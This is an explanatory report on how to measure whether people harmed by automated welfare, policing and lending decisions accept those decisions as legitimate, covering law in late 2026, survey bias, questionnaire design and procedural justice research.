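# Measuring whether people harmed by AI decisions accept them as legitimate

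## The problem: what acceptance after a harmful AI decision means and why it is hard to measure

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or shapes decisions that staff make. Welfare agencies use such systems to stop benefits and demand repayments, police forces use them to mark people as suspects, and banks and employers use them to reject applicants. A person who receives such a decision can usually ask for an explanation, ask for a human to review it, or appeal. After a large failure, a government may also apologise and pay compensation. Institutions offer these accountability mechanisms partly to correct errors, but they also hope that the people they harmed will come to see their actions as legitimate, or at least stop disputing them.

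Acceptance is a belief, so researchers can in principle find out whether people harmed by an AI decision see it as legitimate by asking them. But the people who appealed are the easiest to reach, because an appeal leaves a file, an outcome and often a satisfaction survey. People who did not appeal received the same kind of letter, but the institution never heard from them.

### How an automated decision reaches a person

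The simplest systems apply a fixed rule to data, without machine learning. For example, an agency compares the income a claimant declared with the income in a tax record, and if the two differ, the software stops the payment or issues a debt notice. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked this way, raising unlawful debts against welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income. Such a rule is easy to write down, but it makes the same mistake each time it meets the same kind of case, so a rule that assumes steady earnings will keep misjudging casual workers.

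Other systems use a model trained on past cases to give each new claim a score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent or mistaken. Staff then investigate the claims with the highest scores. An official formally makes each decision, but the scores determine which files the official opens. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a model of this kind helped to select families whom the tax authority wrongly pursued.

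Developers of such models can seldom measure what they care about. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that developers must instead predict an observable stand-in, which can diverge from the real quantity, as health costs do from health needs. The same problem arises with fraud, because an agency's records contain only the fraud its investigators found, which depends on where they looked.

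The claimant sees only a letter. She may not know that a score led someone to review her file, or that software rather than an official compared two numbers. Researchers who ask what she thought of "the algorithm" may therefore be asking about something she never knew existed.

### Harm, error, legitimacy and fairness

An adverse decision leaves a person worse off. A wrong decision is an adverse decision that the facts or the law did not support. If an agency stops the benefit of someone who has moved abroad and lost the entitlement, the decision is adverse but may well be right. Here, the harmed population means everyone who received the adverse decisions under study, including people whose cases the agency judged correctly. The definition is this broad because nobody knows at the outset which decisions were wrong, and because people who were not entitled to the benefit still form a view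 of how the agency treated them.

Computer scientists who work on "recourse" have sometimes blurred this distinction. They use the term to mean advice on what a person could change to get a better answer next time. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* that recourse implicitly assumes the decision was correct, whereas an appeal allows that it rested on faulty or incomplete data. If a claimant's file contains another person's wages, for example, she needs someone to correct the file, and advice about her earnings won't help.

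A good track record does not settle an individual case either. As Huang and Grote describe justification, experts can justify using a model by showing that it is reliable across the whole population, but a person who contests a decision is arguing about one case. A system that is right 98 times in 100 is still wrong about two people, and the 98 correct decisions are irrelevant to their complaints.

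Legitimacy has two meanings. Normative legitimacy concerns whether an authority and its decision meet standards of justification, regardless of what anyone believes. Perceived legitimacy is a person's belief that the authority had the right to decide as it did and that the decision deserves respect. The two can easily differ, since a person may pay an unlawful debt without complaint because the letter looked official, or resent a lawful and accurate decision for years.

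Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy and argues that accuracy alone does not produce it. People also want to know who set the rules, to hear reasons they can follow, and to have a way to get decisions reviewed. Abiri's main evidence comes from social media companies, which gave far more people a way to be heard while the public came to doubt that a handful of firms should set the rules. This supports the general point that performance and legitimacy differ, but it is weaker evidence about people harmed by a decision, because it concerns the public at large. Most taxpayers could think well of a welfare agency while nearly everyone who lost a benefit thought it had no right to act as it did, and a national opinion poll would barely reflect the views of those who lost benefits.

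Fairness can also refer to the procedure or the outcome. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority made a decision. It covers whether people could give their side, whether the decision-maker was neutral and respectful, and whether it gave reasons. Fairness of outcome is whether people got what they were due, while outcome favourability is simply how far they got what they wanted. A person can receive an unfair result after a fair hearing, or an undeserved benefit after no hearing at all. Abiri relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when the authority explains itself well. Attitudes toward a procedure are hard to measure after an appeal, because people who won may praise it for giving them the result they wanted.

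Decision acceptance means willingness to live with a decision without further dispute. Some people accept a decision because they come to think it was right, or at least properly made. Others resign themselves to it because disputing it further seems useless or too expensive, though they still think it illegitimate. Resignation and agreement look the same in an agency's files.

### What institutions offer, and what each thing is for

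People need notice first, because they cannot question a decision they do not know about. A good notice also discloses that software played a part and gives the procedure and deadline for objecting. Lyons and colleagues draw on reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, about US state agencies that gave no notice of a decision, explained it inadequately, or left out how to appeal.

An explanation is supposed to let the person understand the decision and judge whether it was sound. One popular form is the counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have altered the result. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, but Huang and Grote doubt that they help much when someone wants to overturn a decision. If the bank recorded the income wrongly,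 the explanation mentions income but doesn't reveal that the figure is false. The applicant, who has the least access to the system, must find the error unaided. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of "what if" queries to the model themselves, which might expose some errors that a single explanation hides. Their argument is a conceptual one about kinds of failure, so it doesn't establish how claimants would fare with such a tool.

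In human review, a staff member with the authority to change the result looks at the case again. The reviewer should notice what the software could not take into account and give the person somebody to talk to. An appeal is a formal challenge, heard inside the institution or by an outside body such as a tribunal, that can reverse the decision and restore what the person lost. It is also meant to give the person a voice, so institutions hope it will help even those who lose. In practice, appeals often fall short of these aims. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about content moderation. Of the 230 who had appealed, many found no instructions for doing so or never received a reply.

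An apology and compensation usually come later, once an institution has admitted that it did wrong. By apologizing, the institution acknowledges that it was at fault, which matters to people whom officials had treated as cheats. Compensation covers losses that reversing the decision does not undo, such as an eviction in the third month when the benefit was restored only after eight.

Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, which had proposed that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Submitters disagreed about what the ability to contest a decision consists of, but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. They mostly wanted the same processes that already exist for human decisions.

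### What the law requires in late 2026

In the European Union, the main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly serious effects. There are three exceptions: contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance points to an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but leaves open how that review should work. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters more for welfare. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards, so a claimant's rights can differ between member states.

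Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to apply to risk scores because it covers only solely automated decisions, and an official usually makes the final decision after seeing the score. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *The Digital Omnibus* that the original proposal would weaken Article 22 and that the member states' first compromise draft dropped that change. The member states announced their common position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that negotiations on a final text must wait for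 the European Parliament's position, due in February. The existing article remains in force in the meantime.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 86 (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024), a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right extends to decisions that staff base on a system's output, so it covers risk scores that Article 22 can miss. It applies to most uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive fields, including public benefits and law enforcement. However, simple data matching may not count as AI under the Act.

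Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and left that date unchanged. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk now start only on 2 December 2027, as does the duty to tell people that such a system is in use on them. A claimant probably could not get much from Article 86 before then. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

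The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions by software alone, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

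Those safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Ministers can define that phrase by regulation, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently. Two claimants with the same loss may therefore have different rights because an official glanced at one of the files. The Act also lets a police force withhold all four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if it promptly reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never learn of the decision or its reconsideration, and so would not appear in any study of appellants.

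None of these provisions requires an apology. The GDPR lets people claim compensation only for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and an adverse decision is not in itself a breach.

### An agency that reports 50% acceptance

In an invented example, an agency's automated system stops the benefits of 10,000 people in a year. Of these, 1,000 appeal. The agency decides every appeal, and 600 people win while 400 lose, an overturn rate of 60%. It then asks all 1,000 whether they accept how it treated them, and all of them answer. Of those who won, 70% say yes, compared with 20% of those who lost.

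| Group | People | Accept how the agency treated them |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and won | 600 | 420 |
| Appealed and lost | 400 | 80 |
| All who appealed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Never appealed | 9,000 | unknown |
| Harmed population | 10,000 | unknown |

The agency divides 500 by 1,000 and reports 50% acceptance. That figure covers only a tenth of the 10,000 people who lost a benefit, because nobody has asked the other 9,000. The 500 people known to accept their treatment are 5% of the 10,000.

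Applying the 50% to everyone would be survivorship bias, the error of counting only the people who remain visible at the end of a process. To appear in the agency's survey, a claimant had to receive the letter, understand it, suspect a mistake, find out that she could appeal, and have the time and nerve to see the appeal through. Lyons and colleagues say that cost, time and ignorance of legal rights keep people from challenging decisions in court, and they find this especially worrying when automated decisions affect vulnerable communities. They acknowledge a related gap in their own material, since most of the submissions they read came from academics and the private sector, and few came from people likely to be subject to such decisions.

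There is no reason to expect the 9,000 to resemble the 1,000, so omitting them could bias the result. Some of them probably knew that they were no longer entitled to the benefit and had no quarrel with the agency, which would make true acceptance higher than the survey's figure. Others thought the decision outrageous but saw no point in fighting it, or never understood that they could, which would make true acceptance lower. The survey doesn't show which group is larger. Researchers have ways to reach people who never appealed, and to limit how far their absence could distort the result, but all of them need information that the agency in this example did not collect.

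The overturn rate also does not show how many of the 10,000 decisions were wrong. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so we cannot apply the 60% rate to every decision and conclude that 6,000 were wrong. The total could still be higher than the 600 that were overturned, because some wrong decisions may not have been appealed.

Even for the people it covers, the 50% depends on the overturn rate, because it averages winners and losers together. If the agency had upheld only 300 of the 1,000 appeals, and winners and losers had felt exactly as before, acceptance would have been 35%. The figure also depends on who appeals. Suppose the agency makes its appeal form harder to find, which deters 200 people who would have lost and left angry. Now 800 people appeal and the same 500 accept their treatment, so the agency can report 62.5%, even though it has treated nobody better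 and 200 people have lost their chance to be heard.

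## Choosing what to ask: legitimacy, trust, acceptance and resignation

The agency in the invented example asked its 1,000 appellants only whether they accepted how it had treated them. A yes could mean agreement, hope of better treatment next time or resignation, so researchers who want to know which one an appellant meant have to ask about each separately. They also have to choose a definition of legitimacy, because the main ones lead to different questions.

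### What the main definitions would have researchers ask

Tyler, whose work on procedural justice dominates this field, counts an authority as legitimate when people believe that its decisions and rules are right or proper and that they ought to follow them. The criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe report in *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012) that Tyler's original survey measure combined a felt obligation to obey the law with support for legal authorities, and that later versions added trust in institutions and cynicism about the law. For someone who has lost a benefit, the equivalent question is whether she feels she ought to go along with the decision.

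Questions about obligation suit a police force or a welfare agency better than a bank, since a rejected loan applicant has nothing to obey. The sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition covers all three. He described legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within some shared system of norms and beliefs. A researcher who follows Suchman would ask whether it was appropriate for the bank to decide the application in this way. The drawback of such a broad definition is that "desirable" also covers mere satisfaction with the result.

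The political theorist David Beetham thought power legitimate if those who hold it follow the rules, if beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and if people express their consent through actions such as voting. As Bottoms and Tankebe recount, he objected that researchers who equate legitimacy with belief in it cannot explain why people grant it at one time and withdraw it at another. His second condition suggests asking people about the rule as well as the agency's conduct. A casual worker may agree that the agency should recover overpayments but think it indefensible to calculate her debt by averaging a year's income. A court decides whether the averaging was lawful, and her opinion on that is evidence only of perceived legitimacy.

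### Is obligation part of legitimacy?

Bottoms and Tankebe started a dispute by arguing that a feeling of obligation does not establish legitimacy. People may feel they have to obey because they have weighed up the penalties or cannot imagine an alternative. Max Weber, whose writings shaped the debate, was prepared to count authority as legitimate even when people go along with it out of "weakness and helplessness because there is no acceptable alternative". Bottoms and Tankebe reject this because it leaves researchers unable to tell legitimate authority from power that people merely obey. They criticise a European survey that asked people how far it was their duty to back police decisions they disagreed with. One respondent could take "duty" to mean a legal duty, another a moral duty, and a third only "I have to do this".

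Other criminologists went further and treated obligation as a result of legitimacy rather than part of it. In *Clarifying the Contours of the Police Legitimacy Measurement Debate*, Trinkner (2019) reviews a related disagreement over whether lawfulness, procedural justice, fair outcomes and effectiveness are sources of legitimacy, as Tyler holds, or components of it, as Tankebe does.

Whether the definition of legitimacy includes procedural justice affects what a study of redress can find out. If researchers build procedural justice into their legitimacy score, any appeal that people find fair will raise the score automatically, and researchers can't tell whether the fair hearing changed people's view of the agency's right to decide. It is safer to measure the belief in that right, the perceived fairness of the procedure and the sense of obligation separately, because researchers can combine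 the three scores later but can't recover them from a single score.

Some evidence suggests that people can tell the motives apart. Survey researchers have written statements about moral obligation ("I feel a moral obligation to obey the police") and others about fear or lack of choice ("I only obey the police because I am afraid of them"). Among 510 Scottish drivers who returned a questionnaire after a traffic stop, the answers formed two distinct, weakly related scales. A change in how officers conducted the stops affected moral obligation but not the other scale. However, only 6.6% of the drivers replied, and a roadside check is much less serious than losing a benefit. *Measuring normative obligation to obey the police* examined the structure of the moral obligation scale in a national online sample of 1,509 volunteers, and later work added items that made the scale more consistent.

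Trust also needs its own question. Bottoms and Tankebe define it as an expectation about what someone will do in future, whereas legitimacy concerns the right to exercise power now. In their example, residents of nationalist West Belfast during the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland, rejected the official police force as an imposition and expected it to treat their community unfairly. They still reported burglaries to it for insurance purposes and trusted it to handle them professionally, which it did. Surveys of parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal asked about trust, so by this argument the parents' answers are not direct evidence of legitimacy.

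### The trouble with a single rating

Martin and Waldman measured legitimacy with a single slider in their experiments on algorithmic decisions. A slider is quick and can work for comparing reactions to different versions of a short story about a stranger. But a person living with the decision has more reasons for choosing a number. If she rates "I accept the decision" 4 out of 5, she may believe in it, fear the agency or have given up, and no statistical analysis of that one number can separate these reasons.

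Even onlookers' fairness ratings depend on beliefs that the ratings do not record. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction systems for fairness on a seven-point scale. Participants were sometimes told how accurate a separate model would be for each of two racial groups. They preferred a system with equal accuracy for both groups when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no such information. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often rated a system that kept the gap as fairer, but they were less tolerant of a gap they attributed to unbalanced data collection. Claimants must guess at causes with much less information, so a survey should include a question about what they think happened to them.

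Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, replaced the single rating with six statements about agreement with the decision, understanding of the process, whether the system used appropriate factors, fairness of the process, whether the person deserved the outcome, and trust. With separate statements, someone can agree with a decision and still object to how the system reached it. The participants, 150 law students and young lawyers, used the statements to judge invented cases about car insurance, an overbooked flight and a business loan.

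The set needs changes before researchers use it with harmed people. Its trust statement is "I would trust this system's decision more than a human's decision", so a claimant who trusts neither would give the same answer as one who trusts both equally. Asking a mother whether she deserved to lose her rent money is also more personal than asking a law student whether an imaginary passenger deserved to lose his seat.

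Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, separate people's judgment of one decision from their judgment of the whole system, and expect trust in the institution to influence both. Their framework is at an early stage and has not been tested with survey data. But the separation makes sense for welfare, where a claimant may think it reasonable to check incomes by computer yet still be certain the computer was wrong about her.

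### A short questionnaire

The sample items below illustrate these distinctions for a benefit decision. They are not a validated scale. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) or answer "don't know".

| What the items measure | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | I am willing to leave this decision as it stands. |
| Legitimacy of this decision | The agency had the right to decide as it did in my case. The decision deserves to be respected. |
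| Legitimacy of this system | It is right for the agency to use software in decisions like mine. |
| Legitimacy of this institution | The agency is a proper body to decide who receives this benefit. |
| Trust | I expect the agency to treat me fairly in future. |
| Voice | I was able to give my side. Nobody took any notice of what I said. |
| Neutrality | The agency applied the same rules to me as to others. The agency had made up its mind about me in advance. |
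| Respect | The agency treated me with respect. The agency treated me like a cheat. |
| Reasons | The agency gave me reasons I could follow. The agency kept the real reasons from me. |
| Outcome fairness | I got the result I was due. The result ignored my circumstances. |
| Resignation | I did not take this further because it seemed useless. I would take it further if it cost me no money or effort. |
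| Fear | I kept quiet in case the agency made things worse for me. |

Before any of these items, the interviewer should ask an open question about what the person thinks led to the decision. Otherwise some claimants would first learn from the item about the system that software played a part, and their answer to it would be an opinion about software in general. The interviewer also needs to record what result the person wanted and what they got, because how favourable the outcome was can influence every other answer.

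The fairness items follow a workplace scale that the psychologist Jason Colquitt published in 2001. It covers the procedure, the outcome, personal treatment and the information people received. Researchers can adapt it easily. *Organizational Justice*, a guide from QIC-WD, a US centre that works on child welfare staffing, gives the questions with a blank for the outcome, which could be a benefit decision or a police stop.

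The 2001 scale consists only of questions about fair treatment, which leaves a gap when measuring people who feel wronged. Someone who says that she could express her views "to a very small extent" may have had no chance to speak, or may have spoken at length to an official who ignored her. Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015), in *Adding the "In" to Justice*, therefore paired each question with its opposite, such as whether a person's views went unheard, and reversed the scoring of the new items. In a field study, the longer scale explained more of the differences in how people reacted than existing scales did. Participants were judging their supervisors at work, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to welfare decisions. The sample items for voice, neutrality, respect, reasons and outcome fairness use the same pairing.

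Voice has its own row because it may differ from the rest of procedural justice. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2014), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, tested Colquitt's scale in a public sector setting and found the expected four dimensions, along with signs of a fifth for voice. An appeal can give people a hearing without making the agency more neutral, and a combined score would obscure that difference.

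Researchers can average the two items in a pair after reverse-scoring the negative one, but they should not average across the rows, because a mean of respect, fear and legitimacy has no clear meaning.

### Two people who stop disputing

Imagine that the agency's income-matching software sends Nadia and Paul demands for $1,200 each. Both object. A reviewer phones Nadia, goes through her payslips with her and shows her a week of overtime she had forgotten to report. Paul sends his payslips three times and gets the same standard reply each time. After eight months he misses a shift to wait on the agency's phone line, and decides he can't afford to go on. Both agree to pay in instalments, and the agency closes both files with the same code.

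| Item | Nadia | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| I am willing to leave this decision as it stands. | 4 | 4 |
| The agency had the right to decide as it did in my case. | 4 | 2 |
| The decision deserves to be respected. | 4 | 1 |
| The agency gave me reasons I could follow. | 5 | 1 |
| I did not take this further because it seemed useless. | 1 | 5 |
| I would take it further if it cost me no money or effort. | 1 | 5 |

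A survey with only the acceptance item would count both as successes. The other answers show that Nadia came to agree with the agency, while Paul resigned himself to a decision he still thinks illegitimate. The last item is especially useful because it sets aside the burden of disputing, and Paul's 5 shows that he would have continued without that burden. These answers don't show whether either debt was correct. Nadia's reviewer could have been persuasive but wrong, and whether her acceptance would then be good is a separate question.

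Many people will fall between these two. Somebody can be worn out and also think the agency had a point, so researchers should let respondents rate every reason instead of ticking one. *Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2018) found a similar mix among small-business owners in New Zealand, who could hold more than one attitude to paying tax at once, cooperating in some circumstances and defying in others. It also distinguished resistance, a grievance about how an authority does its work, from disengagement and game playing, in which people question why the authority exists at all. Fair treatment could reduce resistance, but disengagement and game playing were harder to change. If that holds for welfare, a better hearing might win Paul back while he is still angry about the phone line, but do little once he has rejected the agency altogether.

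Questionnaires for these attitudes, known as motivational postures, already exist. Kołodziej's *Validation of the Polish version of the Motivational Postures (Toward Taxes) Questionnaire* describes a 29-item version covering commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. *How do individuals interact with the police?* (2025) adapts the idea to policing, in Spanish. Twenty-nine items may be too many for a general survey of harmed people, but researchers could give them to a smaller group to check what the short resignation items measure.

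### What behaviour can add

Agencies already record many of the actions people take in response to decisions, and these records include people who would never fill in a survey. Actions also seem like firmer evidence than survey answers, but people can take the same action for quite different reasons, so each measure can overstate or understate acceptance.

Compliance is the weakest evidence that people accept a decision as legitimate. If an agency recovers a debt by deducting repayments from later benefits, everyone complies, whatever they think of the debt. Even people who pay voluntarily may do so because they fear a penalty. Someone who doesn't pay may fully accept that she owes the money but not have it.

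People may claim a benefit again because they have no other income, not because they have regained confidence in the agency. They may still consider it illegitimate and deal with it anyway, much as the burglary victims of West Belfast dealt with the police. People who do not claim again may have found work. Researchers should therefore compare only people who still qualify for the benefit, and should ask those who do not claim again why.

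Claimants may avoid contact because they fear that any phone call will set off another check. Contact also falls when a problem is solved, so an agency could easily read a drop in calls and complaints as satisfaction. Missed appointments and unopened letters are somewhat better signs of avoidance, although illness and a change of address can also cause them.

Continuing a dispute shows that the person rejects the decision, but it can also show some faith in the body that hears the case. Bottoms and Tankebe cite Stephen Ellmann's research on Black South Africans who used the courts to claim their civil liberties under apartheid. Ellmann concluded that they granted the courts some legitimacy, even though they regarded the wider system as deeply immoral. A claimant who takes her case from the agency to a tribunal may likewise reject the agency but believe in the tribunal. The number of people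 who continue a dispute also depends on practical matters such as deadlines and free legal advice, so a fall in disputes after a local advice centre closes is not evidence that more people accept the decisions.

Behaviour is most informative when people had a real choice and researchers can link what they did to their answers. If Paul pays his instalments, says he would reopen the case if it were free, and later forgoes a benefit he qualifies for, these facts together suggest resignation rather than acceptance, though none of them would be enough alone.

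### When to ask, and what "restored" means

Institutions like to say that redress restores trust or legitimacy. To restore something is to bring it back to an earlier level, so the claim requires at least three measurements: before the adverse decision, after the decision but before the mechanism has run its course, and after the mechanism has finished. Suppose that a group's average legitimacy score is 3.8 before the decision, 2.0 after it and 2.9 after the appeals. The score fell by 1.8 points and recovered 0.9, so half of the loss came back:

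Share restored = (2.9 − 2.0) ÷ (3.8 − 2.0) = 0.5

The calculation works for group averages but not for individuals, because some people's scores will barely have fallen, and dividing by a fall close to zero gives absurd results. If nobody recorded the 3.8, researchers can still report that legitimacy rose by 0.9 points, but not that it was restored. If they also lack the 2.0, they know only that legitimacy now stands at 2.9, which might reflect a recovery or a further decline.

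Studies often lack a baseline because researchers usually start after the scandal. Bottoms and Tankebe mention a study that followed serious adolescent offenders in two US cities for 18 months and found their views of legitimacy remarkably stable. The study did not record their views before their first contact with the justice system, so it could not detect any change that contact had caused. Asking people afterwards to recall their earlier opinion is a poor substitute, because someone who has just fought an agency for a year may no longer remember having thought well of it. Comparing these people with similar claimants who received no adverse decision is better, provided that the two groups started with similar views.

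One baseline survey may not be enough either. In 2020, researchers surveyed 645 adults in four US states twice, three weeks apart, before police murdered George Floyd, and once afterwards. Moral obligation to obey the police was stable between the first two surveys and fell after the murder. Obedience out of fear or coercion rose between the first two surveys and again after the murder. With only one earlier survey, the researchers could have attributed the entire rise to the murder.

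An agency could collect baselines by adding a few of the items to a routine survey of everyone who claims a benefit, before it knows who will receive an adverse decision. Researchers should then survey people at set times after the date of the decision letter, for example at one, six and twelve months. They could instead survey appellants when their appeals end, but people who never appealed have no such date, and winners would still be feeling relief that may not last. Since appeals differ in length, researchers need to record which stage each person has reached at each survey.

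### Checking that the questions mean the same to everyone

A comparison between groups, or between two dates, is sound only if the questions work in the same way for both. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. They treat legitimacy as something that they cannot observe directly and that influences the answers to several items. For each item, the model is:

Answer = starting point + loading × legitimacy + error

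The loading is how strongly answers to an item depend on legitimacy, and the starting point is the average answer if legitimacy were zero. Suppose that two language groups have the same average legitimacy, 3.0, and that an item has a loading of 0.8 in both. In the original language, the item's starting point is 0.5, so the average answer is 2.9. The translation uses a milder word for "respected", which raises the starting point to 1.0 and the average answer to 3.4. A researcher who compared the two averages would report a difference in legitimacy that does not exist.

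Researchers usually start by checking that the same items group together in both populations, which shows that the questionnaire has the same broad structure. They then test whether the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to the underlying attitude, are equal. If they are, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether voice matters more to one group than to the other. To compare average scores, they also need equal intercepts, meaning that people with the same underlying attitude would give the same average answer to each item in both groups. If one item fails, they can drop it or let it differ between the groups, as long as enough other items pass. The tests typically need a few hundred people in each group, which is hard to recruit from small minorities.

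A well-translated questionnaire still has to be validated. Kołodziej took three studies to validate the Polish questionnaire, the first of which tested whether the translated items had the expected structure. Questionnaires on algorithmic fairness are newer and need more validation. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that existing research is too Western, and wrote a bilingual survey for university students in Bangladesh about matters such as ride-sharing and beauty filters. Scenarios from the students' daily lives help them understand the questions, but do not make their scores comparable with those from other countries. The concept of legitimacy itself may also fit some societies less well than others. *The Anatomy of Police Legitimacy* cites a criminologist's doubts about how far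 the procedural justice view of legitimacy applies in diverse, mobile societies.

Besides comparing language groups, researchers studying redress should compare people who appealed with people who did not, and the same people before and after the decision. A claimant who once took "fair" to mean polite may take it to mean accurate after being given a wrongful debt. Researchers can detect such shifts by interviewing a few people from each group and asking them to explain aloud how they understood every question. These interviews are feasible when the groups are too small for the statistical test.

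The test can also miss bias caused by fear. People who still depend on the agency may be afraid of it and so give more favourable answers to every item. Their answers can then fit the model perfectly, and their fear will be mistaken for higher legitimacy. An independent survey team can reduce that fear by promising not to pass on individual answers, and it should do so before the first question.

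## How far a fair process can make up for a bad outcome

Nadia came to agree that she owed the debt after a reviewer phoned her and went through her payslips. This fits research on courts, police and employers, which finds that people generally take a bad decision better if they think the authority made it fairly. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. But the reviewer also showed Nadia a week of overtime she had forgotten, so she had reason to think the agency was right. A considerate phone call may do much less to help a claimant accept the decision when her payslips prove the agency wrong.

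### Why people care about the procedure

In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed that people judge a procedure by how much control it gives them. They distinguished process control, the opportunity to present evidence, from decision control, a say over the final decision. Parties to a court case leave the decision to the judge, but they can influence it through the evidence they present. A claimant who appeals is in much the same position, because she can't overrule the agency but can show somebody her payslips. On this account, she values the hearing mainly because it improves her chance of getting the right result.

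Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988. They argued that people infer from how an authority treats them whether it regards them as full members of the community, so a respectful hearing matters to them even if it doesn't change the decision. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich divide procedural justice along similar lines, into fair decision-making (voice and neutrality) and fair personal treatment (trust and respect).

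Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations in 1990 by having an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set it, some only after hearing that it was already fixed, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, as the control account predicts. But students who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did, which control cannot explain. This result is encouraging for an agency that wants its appeals to help even those who lose. It is also why the psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation.

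### Tyler's study in Chicago

The best-known evidence from real encounters with authority is Tyler's survey of Chicago residents. *What Is Procedural Justice?* reports his telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,575 people in the spring of 1984. Of these, 652 had had substantial dealings with the police or courts in the previous year. Almost half of this group had called the police for help, 31% had been stopped by the police and 23% had gone to court.

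Tyler asked people how fair the procedure and the outcome were, and how favourable the outcome was. He then estimated how strongly each judgment was related to their reactions, holding the other judgments constant. A coefficient of 0.33 means that people who rated the procedure one standard deviation fairer were about a third of a standard deviation more satisfied.

| Reaction | Fairness of procedure | Fairness of outcome |
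|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with treatment | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Views of the authorities (average) | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Procedural fairness was more closely related to people's opinions of the authorities than to their satisfaction with the result. Researchers who ask only about the decision could therefore miss an effect on how people view the agency.

Tyler also found that people's fairness judgments explained another 24% of the variation in their reactions on average after he controlled for how favourable their results and treatment were, while favourability explained only about 1% more after he controlled for fairness. In *The role of perceived injustice in defendants' evaluations of their courtroom experience*, Tyler found something similar among traffic and misdemeanour defendants, whose case outcomes explained no further variation in their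 attitudes to courts and judges.

Outcomes may matter more than this suggests. The Chicago residents who got favourable results tended to rate both the procedure and the outcome as fairer. If winning leads people to think well of the procedure, the calculation attributes an effect of winning to procedural fairness. Tyler acknowledged that his data were correlational and could not establish which judgment caused which.

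The study also shows what people look for in a fair procedure. The strongest of seven influences was how hard they thought the authorities had tried to be fair (coefficient 0.30), followed by honesty (0.23), ethical conduct (0.21), which Tyler measured by politeness and concern for people's rights, and the opportunity to present their case (0.17). A claimant who receives a computer-generated letter can't easily tell whether anyone tried to be fair, so seeing that a reviewer made an effort might matter more to her than to someone who has faced a judge. Knowing of an organisation that would hear a complaint also had an influence (0.14), although only a third of people knew of one. A right to complain may therefore affect people who never use it, as long as they know it exists.

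A year later, Tyler interviewed 804 of the residents again, and 291 of them reported substantial dealings with the police or courts. Because he had recorded their earlier attitudes, he could estimate how the experience had changed those attitudes, which most studies of redress cannot do. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he concluded that people comply with the law more when they see the authorities as legitimate, and that this view depends on whether they think the authorities use fair procedures. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, called the repeated interviews the study's great strength but also the part most in need of replication, because they had the smallest samples and several causal models might fit the same data.

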